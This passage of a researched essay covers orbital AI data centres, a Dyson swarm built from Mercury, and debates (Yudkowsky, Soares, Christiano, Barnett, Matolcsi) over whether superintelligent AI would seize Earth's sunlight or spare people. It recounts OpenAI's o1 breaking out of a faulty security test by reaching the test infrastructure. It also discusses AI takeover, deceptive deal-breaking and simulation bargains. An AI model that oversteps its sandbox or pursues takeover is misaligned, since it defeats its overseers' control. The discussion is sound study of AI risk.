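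Training a large model also requires chips to exchange results constantly. Commercial laser links between satellites carry up to 100 gigabits per second, and the Google team wants about 10,000. To reach that rate, it proposes flying 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, each 100 to 200 metres from its neighbours. Its equipment reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory bench test.

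Other designs join the hardware together. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, propose hanging computers and panels along a tether to make stations of 2 to 20 MW. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) combines power generation, computing and cooling in a single panel and uses half-metre copper links. Radio or laser signals take only a few milliseconds to reach the ground, so users would hardly notice the delay.

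### Would it be cheaper?

Forethought compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware.

| Location | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Earth, own solar power with batteries | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
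| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

Chips and other computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in every row. Even if launches, panels and radiators were free, moving to orbit would save only about 30% compared with the cheapest option on Earth. Cheap sunlight is therefore a weak reason to leave Earth while chips cost this much, but it would be a much stronger one if automated factories made chips cheap.

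The consultancy Thunder Said Energy is more pessimistic and estimates that data centres in space would cost about twice as much as those on the ground. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Forethought's favourable results depend on Starship flying at least ten times between replacements. No Starship upper stage had flown twice when Forethought's study appeared in May 2026.

### What has flown

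Only very small computers have reached orbit so far. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with one NVIDIA H100 GPU and trained a small AI model on it. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

Google launched the first test satellite for its Project Suncatcher research effort on 1 October 2026. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* describes the satellite as the size of a refrigerator, with four AI chips and roughly the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. Google has confirmed contact with the satellite, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*, but Google has not yet shown that its chips can work in orbit for years or that satellites can fly in close formation.

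Rockets have made more progress. By late November 2026 SpaceX had caught a returning Starship upper stage with the arms of its launch tower, although the booster had exploded a day earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The catch was a necessary step towards cheap launches, but prices will fall only if SpaceX can fly the same vehicles repeatedly with little repair.

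### What companies have announced

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites, for permission to operate up to a million orbiting data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, partly because of the risk of collisions. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX replied that abundant sunlight and radiative cooling would meet the growing demand for AI.

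The FCC approved the system, now named Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and half of the million by 2038, according to Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). It may never build that many, since it once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites but has only about 11,000 in orbit.

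SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, promises to move much faster. He forecasts a first launch in late 2027 and "significant scale in 2028" (Insider.gr, *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*, 2026). The company is more cautious in its share prospectus, where it lists orbital data centres among its risks (Wondrasek, *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*, 2026).

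A million satellites would supply their computers with an average of 175 kW each, or 175 GW in total, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. That is three times what all data centres used in 2025, and a millionth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Power use would have to double another 51 times to reach that of a Type II civilisation.

SpaceX's published satellite design may not provide enough cooling. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. These would have to run at about 80 °C to shed 175 kW, but Forethought puts the practical limit for coolant at 40 to 60 °C. SpaceX would need chips that tolerate more heat, or larger radiators.

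Amazon has suggested that launching the whole constellation could take centuries. This is correct under current rules, because American regulators allow only 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry about 0.5 GW of computing. At that rate, launching all 175 GW would take 350 years. If each satellite lasted five years, no more than about 2.5 GW would ever be working at once. The plan therefore depends on a much higher launch limit, which Forethought thinks the present American government would probably grant.

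### Why rockets from Earth are not enough

The Google team expects the dawn-dusk orbits near Earth to have room for terawatts of computing. Petawatts would need higher orbits and much more material. At 100 watts per kilogram, 10 PW of panels would weigh 100 billion tonnes. Launching them on Starship would add about 1.8 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, more than 40 years of human emissions at the present rate, unless the rocket's methane fuel were made from carbon already in the air.

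A civilisation that wanted a large share of the Sun's output would have to mine and manufacture away from Earth. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a vast number of collectors orbit the Sun and capture much of its light.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines might build a swarm of solar collectors from material mined on Mercury, to show that a civilisation could easily power probes to other galaxies. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows without claiming to know when anyone could build it.

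Mercury is close to the Sun, is rich in metal and has weak gravity. Half its mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would provide 3.9 kg of material per square metre. That would make a layer of solid iron half a millimetre thick, far thicker than a mirror needs to be.

The scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Sunlight there is almost seven times as strong as at Earth, and with a third of it turned into useful power the panels supply about 3 GW. A tenth of that drives electromagnetic launchers, which need about 9 MJ to throw a kilogram off the planet. In five years they launch

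0.1 × 3 × 10⁹ W × 1.58 × 10⁸ s ÷ (9 × 10⁶ J/kg) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁹ kg.

Factories turn half of this material into collectors, enough for about 680 square kilometres at 3.9 kg per square metre. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, the launchers send up 680 times as much material in the next five years, and the cycle repeats.

Six such rounds multiply the area by about 10¹⁷. A sphere at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so 30 years would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years. If every kilogram took a full five years to become part of a working collector, the same assumptions would give about 40 years.

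### The weak points of the scheme

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and changing one efficiency by a factor of two or three would indeed add only a few years. But they account only for energy. Mines, launchers and factories would also have to multiply as fast as the collectors, without human workers, and nobody has yet built a factory that can make all its own parts, even on Earth.

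Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, so finishing in 31 years requires a doubling every seven months. If industry using existing methods doubles every 1.4 years, as Binder's work suggests, the swarm would take 77 years. At the 16-day doubling time of his power system, it would take less than three years. A range from a few years to a century is a fairer summary than 31 years and 85 days.

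Heat is a more serious physical problem. The Quantum Milkman criticises this part of the scheme in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, launching each kilogram takes 9 MJ, and processing and losses take another 81 MJ. About 1 MJ heats a kilogram of rock by 1,000 degrees. If machines did all the processing on Mercury during those last four years, the surface would have to be hotter than 13,000 kelvin to radiate the heat, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

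The processing would therefore have to happen in orbit, and the launchers could waste no more than about a tenth of their energy. The departing rock might then carry away most of the heat.

A thinner swarm would make this much easier. Armstrong and Sandberg mention mirrors a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Even if supporting struts tripled the weight, the swarm would take only 0.3% of Mercury's mass. If the work were spread evenly over 30 years and the launchers wasted a tenth of their energy, the surface would stay at about 440 °C, close to Mercury's present temperature at noon.

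Heat would limit even the finished swarm. A complete shell at Mercury's distance would settle at about 360 °C, too hot for ordinary chips. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 27 °C (300 kelvin), a civilisation would need 8.3 × 10²³ square metres of outward-facing surface, the area of a sphere larger than the orbit of Mars. Light would take nearly half an hour to cross that sphere, so the swarm would have to run many separate minds instead of a single fast one.

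The collectors would also need steering for as long as the swarm lasted. Project Dyson (2026) quotes an estimate by the astronomer Brian Lacki that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. That is plenty of time to use a swarm, but a steering fault could start the damage much sooner.

### Before or after Earth fills up?

Companies are preparing to move computing into orbit even though data centres use only one part in three million of Earth's sunlight. They want to avoid slow grid connections, permits and growing local opposition. Saxena reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could host much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. The move will therefore probably begin long before Earth runs short of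 sunlight.

An early start in space would not guarantee that industry there could take over before Earth reached its limits. Suppose that SpaceX had all 175 GW in orbit when an industrial explosion began on Earth, and that orbital capacity and the economy on Earth then doubled at the same rate. After six doublings, the economy on Earth could grow from 20 TW to about 1.2 PW, the point at which heat from panels on land becomes intolerable for people. Orbit would then supply only about 10 TW. Industry in space would have to start much larger or grow much faster to take over in time.

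Industry in space might well grow faster than industry on Earth once it could build from local material. The same solar panel would generate the energy used to make it seven times sooner in space near Earth than on average land, and about 50 times sooner at Mercury's distance. That time limits how fast industry can grow, so the limit would be higher in space. The first factories would also be small enough to send by rocket. But machines on Earth can already draw on mines, roads, air, water and a complete supply chain. An economy that doubled every 1.4 years would therefore have a strong reason to keep building on Earth for as long as it could, even while the first factories in space were still being developed to copy themselves.

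Some industries could move into space more easily than others. Computing is the best candidate because its product weighs nothing. Shulman expects chips to move off the planet for this reason once waste heat becomes a problem. Houses, food and machines for use on Earth would still have to be made here or brought down from orbit.

Governments could change the order in which industry expands on Earth and in space. A tax on waste heat or a limit on the land that solar panels may cover would make orbit attractive sooner, while a tight limit on launches would keep machines on the ground. American rules currently limit launches tightly but do little to tax waste heat or restrict the land used for panels.

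## Would a civilisation with the whole Sun leave Earth its light?

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would form a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, well inside Earth's orbit. Earth would lose sunlight roughly in proportion to the share of the sphere that the collectors covered, and a complete swarm would leave it with none. Most of the loss would come in the last few years of construction.

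### How the light would go

On their schedule the collectors double about 55 times in 31 years, or once every 0.57 years. If they spread evenly around the Sun, the share of sunlight Earth has lost with t years still to go is

share lost = 2^(−t/0.57).

For each 1% of sunlight lost, Earth would absorb about 2.4 watts per square metre less energy. With the feedbacks that apply to waste heat, that would eventually cool the planet by about 2 K.

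| Time before completion | Sunlight lost | Eventual cooling if building stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0005% | too small to measure |
| 4 years | 0.8% | 1.6 K |
| 3 years | 2.6% | 5 K |
| 2 years | 9% | the oceans probably freeze over |
| 1 year | 30% | the oceans freeze over |
| 7 months | 50% | the oceans freeze over |

For the first 25 years, Earth's loss of sunlight is smaller than the 0.1% by which the Sun's output varies. Going from a 1% loss to total darkness would take about nine years if the collectors doubled every 1.4 years, and under four months if they doubled every 16 days.

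Cold would do serious harm while there was still plenty of light. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by perhaps half a degree, and harvests failed across Europe and New England the next summer. Losing 3% of its sunlight would eventually make Earth about as cold as it was in the last ice age. Ice would spread to the equator at a loss of somewhere between 6% and 9%, according to climate models, because snow and ice reflect so much of the remaining light. But the oceans take years to cool, so a fast-growing swarm would bring darkness before the full cold. The most shade-tolerant plants can live on about 1% of full sunlight, but the swarm would go from covering half the sphere to all of it in seven months.

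Without sunlight, Earth would go on radiating about 240 watts per square metre to space. At that rate the air over land would cool by roughly 2 K a day at first, and continental interiors would be below freezing within a week or two. The sea would freeze over within months near the poles and within years in the tropics. Ice insulates the water beneath it, so the deep ocean would take tens of thousands of years to freeze. Microbes around hot springs on the sea floor could outlive everything on land.

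Whether Earth would freeze in this way, as Soares assumes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, depends on where the swarm's energy goes. If the machines used the power at Mercury's distance and radiated their waste heat equally in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, all of it infrared. Earth would be dark and photosynthesis would stop, but the planet might not freeze. It would freeze if the machines sent most of the power somewhere else, for example in beams to computers beyond Earth's orbit.

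### Why a small price might go unpaid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known argument that machines would take Earth's light anyway. He wrote it in 2024 in reply to supporters of rapid AI development who said superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that owned the whole Sun would give up about that fraction of its energy by leaving Earth its light. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury company LVMH, for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger $77 without a reason to want to, and the machines would likewise need a reason to want to spare Earth's light.

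People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the first country needs 26 hours and the second needs 50. If the first swaps 30 buns for 15 of the second's hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours.

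The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade between two countries with no trade. It doesn't consider whether one country would gain more by taking the other's land. Yudkowsky points out that horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay. People seem to have no hope of paying for their sunlight either. At one-third efficiency, the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 350,000 machine equivalents of a human brain for every person alive. To pay for that light, each person would have to make something the machines valued more than the work of all 350,000.

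Many readers attacked the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he has given roughly 0.1% of his wealth to charity, which is about two million times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth would need. Another pointed out that giving $77 to everyone would cost about $630 billion, nearly four times what he has, whereas the machines would have to spare only one Earth. These replies show that rich people do give away small shares of their wealth, but Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system doesn't provide a reason to care, and he is right about that.

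### Would machines want all of it?

The argument also assumes that machines will keep seeking more energy. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If OpenAI built an AI that settled in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and they get them by rewarding persistence.

His example is OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a program during a security test in 2024, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that it could reach the software that ran the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret the model was looking for.

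That shows how resourceful a model can be in finishing a task, but not that it would pursue anything further once it had finished. By contrast, HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, was trained only to win. Once a win is secure, it makes aimless moves instead of ending the game. Its developers tried penalising slow wins, but this either had no effect or made it play worse. A machine that aimed only to be nearly certain of achieving some limited goal might likewise stop long before it surrounded the Sun.

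Yudkowsky has two answers. The first is that a lazy machine might find it easiest to get its work done by building another machine that isn't lazy. The second is that training probably produces many different goals, and if even one is open-ended, more energy will always be useful. The second answer is stronger because it also applies to a population of AI systems. Even if a few gigawatts were enough for most of them, one that always had a use for more would still build the swarm unless the others stopped it.

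Yudkowsky and Soares make the wider case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, the systems will end up with preferences nobody chose, and that hardly any of those preferences would be best satisfied by keeping people healthy and free. Will MacAskill objected in a review that the book relies too much on an analogy with evolution, even though developers can test and shape a model far more closely than evolution shaped people. He also thinks a system can be imperfectly aligned with human wishes without being inclined to seize power. Clara Collier argued in a review for *Asterisk* magazine that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it hardly defends. If progress is gradual, people can learn from mistakes with weaker systems.

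Both critics doubt that people are so likely to build indifferent machines, or to lose control of them. Neither critic's case depends on such machines leaving Earth its sunlight.

### What a gap would really cost

Yudkowsky's fraction is Earth's share of the Sun's light, not the size of the gap that would let that light through. The figures below follow by simple arithmetic from the sizes and distances of the bodies involved.

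The Sun is a disc about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches every point on Earth from every part of that disc. A gap that keeps all of it visible has to be nearly as wide as the Sun close to the Sun, and narrows to the width of the Earth at Earth's orbit. Mercury's distance is 57.9 ÷ 149.6 = 0.387 of the way, so the gap there has a radius of

0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,371 km ≈ 429,000 km,

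and it takes up

(429,000 km)² ÷ (4 × (57.9 × 10⁶ km)²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere. That is some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. On Arnault's fortune it would come to $2.3 million instead of $77.

Nearly all the light that passes through such a gap misses the Earth. A second layer of collectors further out could catch it, reducing the loss towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Without a second layer, the loss is still only about 1 part in 73,000. An economy that doubled every 1.4 years would make that up in about 15 minutes.

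The gap would have to follow the Earth around the Sun. The collectors could not stay out of the plane of Earth's orbit, because every orbit around the Sun crosses it, but they could turn edge-on as they passed in front of the Earth. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would have to do this every 116 days, for about six and a half hours each time. Somebody would also have to remove broken collectors for as long as the swarm lasted.

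Heat is a bigger problem than steering. If machines near Mercury's distance from the Sun radiated equally in all directions, Earth would receive the swarm's infrared on top of its normal sunlight. A complete swarm would double the energy reaching Earth. In climate models, a runaway greenhouse effect becomes a danger at roughly 6% to 10% more sunlight, so Earth could become uninhabitable when the swarm was only about a tenth complete. The machines would have to point their radiators away from Earth or send the power elsewhere before using it. Either option would take little energy but would restrict the design of the whole swarm. Sparing Earth would therefore take deliberate planning, and machines would be less likely to do it by accident than the small energy requirement suggests.

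### What if machines cared a little?

Paul Christiano accepts that an indifferent AI might kill everyone, but he doubts that AI would be completely indifferent. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* collects the main exchanges on the subject, including his long argument with Soares.

Christiano argues from human behaviour. He estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weaker creatures happened to exist, as long as the sacrifice was small. We are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and we have this trait even though nobody designed us to have it. If an AI's preferences were as varied and messy as those of people and societies, there would be many chances for one of them to include some concern for people. Training would put hardly any pressure on an AI to lose that concern if it used almost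 none of the AI's resources. AI systems also learn from human writing, in a setting where kindness to people is rewarded.

How much care would be enough depends on what it has to buy.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) | 0.38 PW | 20 times the energy people use, but 1/450 of Earth's sunlight |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 174 PW | Earth's sunlight, if outer collectors catch the rest |
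| 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) | 380 PW | the same, with as much again to spare |
| 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) | 380,000 PW | the same, but still too little for a single-layer gap |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 million PW | a gap with no outer collectors |

An AI that cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on people could keep everybody alive under lamps, but it wouldn't leave the sky open, so forests and oceans would be lost. Yudkowsky similarly argues that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would cover everyone alive, and an AI that wanted to keep people would not need a large solar system to do it. Christiano thinks people would not have to die if the AI spent a billionth on them, and a billionth would also be enough to leave Earth its sunlight if the swarm had its second layer.

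Yudkowsky agrees that very slight care would save us, but like Soares, he thinks it would be about as hard to create as full care. In the *Transcript* of his appearance on the podcast Bankless, he compared it to a computer that occasionally runs Windows 11, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. The analogy works if programmers have to put the care in on purpose, but it doesn't address Christiano's view that care might appear without anyone planning it, as it did in us.

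Yudkowsky's reply to that, as Christiano summarises it, is that human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among relatives and allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. A machine would have none of that history. Christiano responds that if ten separate things each made people kinder, kindness is probably easy to arrive at, and a different kind of mind would have its own set of influences towards it. He finds it a more convincing objection that evolution stopped shaping us while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AI as it gets smarter. If kindness made an AI perform worse in training, enough of that training might remove it.

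Soares has a different worry, that a machine might care about people in a way they would hate. *Niceness is unnatural* makes the same point, that human kindness has many particular details, which a very different mind would fill in differently. Soares says that if people met a young alien species, they would probably teach it about friendship instead of just granting its wishes. An AI might change us in the same spirit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, adds that even a kind AI might decide on reflection that its kindness should go to some ideal version of a human rather than to existing people.

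Christiano answers that ordinary helpers don't behave like this, and try something else when the creatures they are helping plainly object. Leaving people alone also takes much less understanding than making their lives perfect. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, taking more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, but wasn't sure where he would end up. On sunlight, Christiano's argument is stronger, because a machine needs a very precise idea of human welfare to run people's lives well, but only a crude one to see that they want the Sun to keep shining.

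Another reason Soares expects the worst is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and the first might not want a rival. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Five brain-equivalents would use about as much power as one human body.

### Could law protect the light?

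AIs could obey the law without being kind. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, expects that many AI systems would share the world and that each would want protection from the rest. They would therefore enforce a legal system, probably one descended from ours. He points out that the United States doesn't invade Costa Rica, which has no army, because an invasion would cost more than it brought in. Killing people for their resources might take little effort, but it would also gain an AI very little and alarm every other AI that might be next.

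Barnett's opponents reply that machines with advanced enough weapons would lose almost nothing by attacking people. They also doubt that AI systems would include people among those whose property they respect. Two machines could respect each other's property because each could hurt the other, and agree not to extend the rule to people. Barnett's case is strongest if power shifts gradually. People would then hold property and make contracts with AI systems over many years, and an attack on human owners would damage rules that machines relied on too.

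Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to start making deals with AIs early. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI that can't get what it wants by cooperating can only pursue it uncooperatively. An AI that could attempt a takeover, but wasn't certain to succeed, might accept a deal instead. Such a deal would be hard to enforce. People would have to know that the AI would keep its side after it no longer needed to, and an AI that planned to break the deal would have good reason to look trustworthy.

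The law would also have to cover sunlight specifically. Owning a house doesn't always include a right to light, though in England an owner whose windows have had daylight for 20 years can usually stop a neighbour from putting up a building that blocks it. No space treaty states a similar right for the Earth. If thousands of separate owners ran the swarm, each could gain a little by leaving its collectors face-on as they crossed the gap, and Earth's loss from any one of them would be too small to notice. Even an agreement that everyone approved of could fail unless somebody monitored the gap and punished cheats.

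### Might machines hedge their bets?

A stranger reply, which Matolcsi traces to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, relies on an AI's uncertainty about its own situation. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that people might succeed in keeping control of AI in some possible futures and fail in others. The successful people could run simulations of young AI systems that believed they had just taken over the world. Any AI that spared its simulated humans would get a real reward. An AI that really had taken over could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. It should therefore spare people if

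p × R > c,

where p is its estimate of the chance that it is being tested, R the reward and c the cost of sparing them. If the reward is ten planets and the cost is one, p has to be above a tenth.

Matolcsi also thinks the simulations may be unnecessary. An AI that could work out what the successful people would do might make the same bargain without simulations, with each side doing its part because it predicts that the other will. Philosophers call this acausal trade, or trade between parties who can never communicate.

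Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had won could run its own simulations, in which sparing people earned nothing, and would probably have far more computers for them. Wei Dai doubted that the successful people would ever keep a promise made today. Once safe, they would have about as much reason to keep it as an adult has to keep a childhood promise to spend his salary on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a very rich adult might well keep that promise if it cost him a hundred-millionth of his money.

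Soares questioned whether enough futures go well for the trade to work. If people succeeded in only one future in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², they could trade away everything they had and still not secure one star for each future that failed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that humans need not be the ones trading. Any species that evolved elsewhere and kept control of its machines might want to rescue others, and he guessed that such species might hold half the universe's resources. If so, a hundred-millionth of what the AI could expect to own would be enough to save us.

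Greenblatt's percentages are guesses about aliens, and nobody has any evidence on whether an AI would reason in this way. But an AI with the whole Sun would give up so little by sparing the Earth that it could do so as a precaution, without finding the argument very convincing. It might also one day meet other powerful civilisations, and having looked after its creators would be an easy way to show them it could be trusted. Aliens who traded with the AI might not want a living planet, though. Soares and Yudkowsky both allow that an AI might store copies of human minds and sell them to aliens, and the copies would need no sunlight.

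### If people stay in control

The simplest way for Earth to keep its light is for people to own the swarm. Most of them would presumably live on Earth or care about someone who did, and they would give up very little by leaving a gap for its light. People already spend roughly 0.1% of the world's income on protecting nature, about 70 times the share that even a single-layer gap would take.

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this. He thinks nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, and would prefer an international treaty that stopped anyone from building one. Christiano is less pessimistic about what would follow a loss of control, but he too thinks losing control would be a serious and irreversible mistake.

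Human owners could still do damage through rivalry or delay. A 1% loss of sunlight would matter to farmers, and with a seven-month doubling time it would come less than four years before the swarm was complete. Governments would have to agree on the gap for Earth's sunlight, and on where the swarm could send its heat, before there were enough collectors for people on Earth to feel any effect. They have been slow to deal with carbon dioxide despite decades of warning.

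Owners who no longer lived on Earth might also see it differently. If most people eventually lived in space, Earth would be one of many claims on a public budget, and keeping its sky clear would depend on how much they still valued the planet. Christiano considers the swarm a smaller danger than the industrial growth that would precede it, which could wreck the climate long before anyone had to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight.
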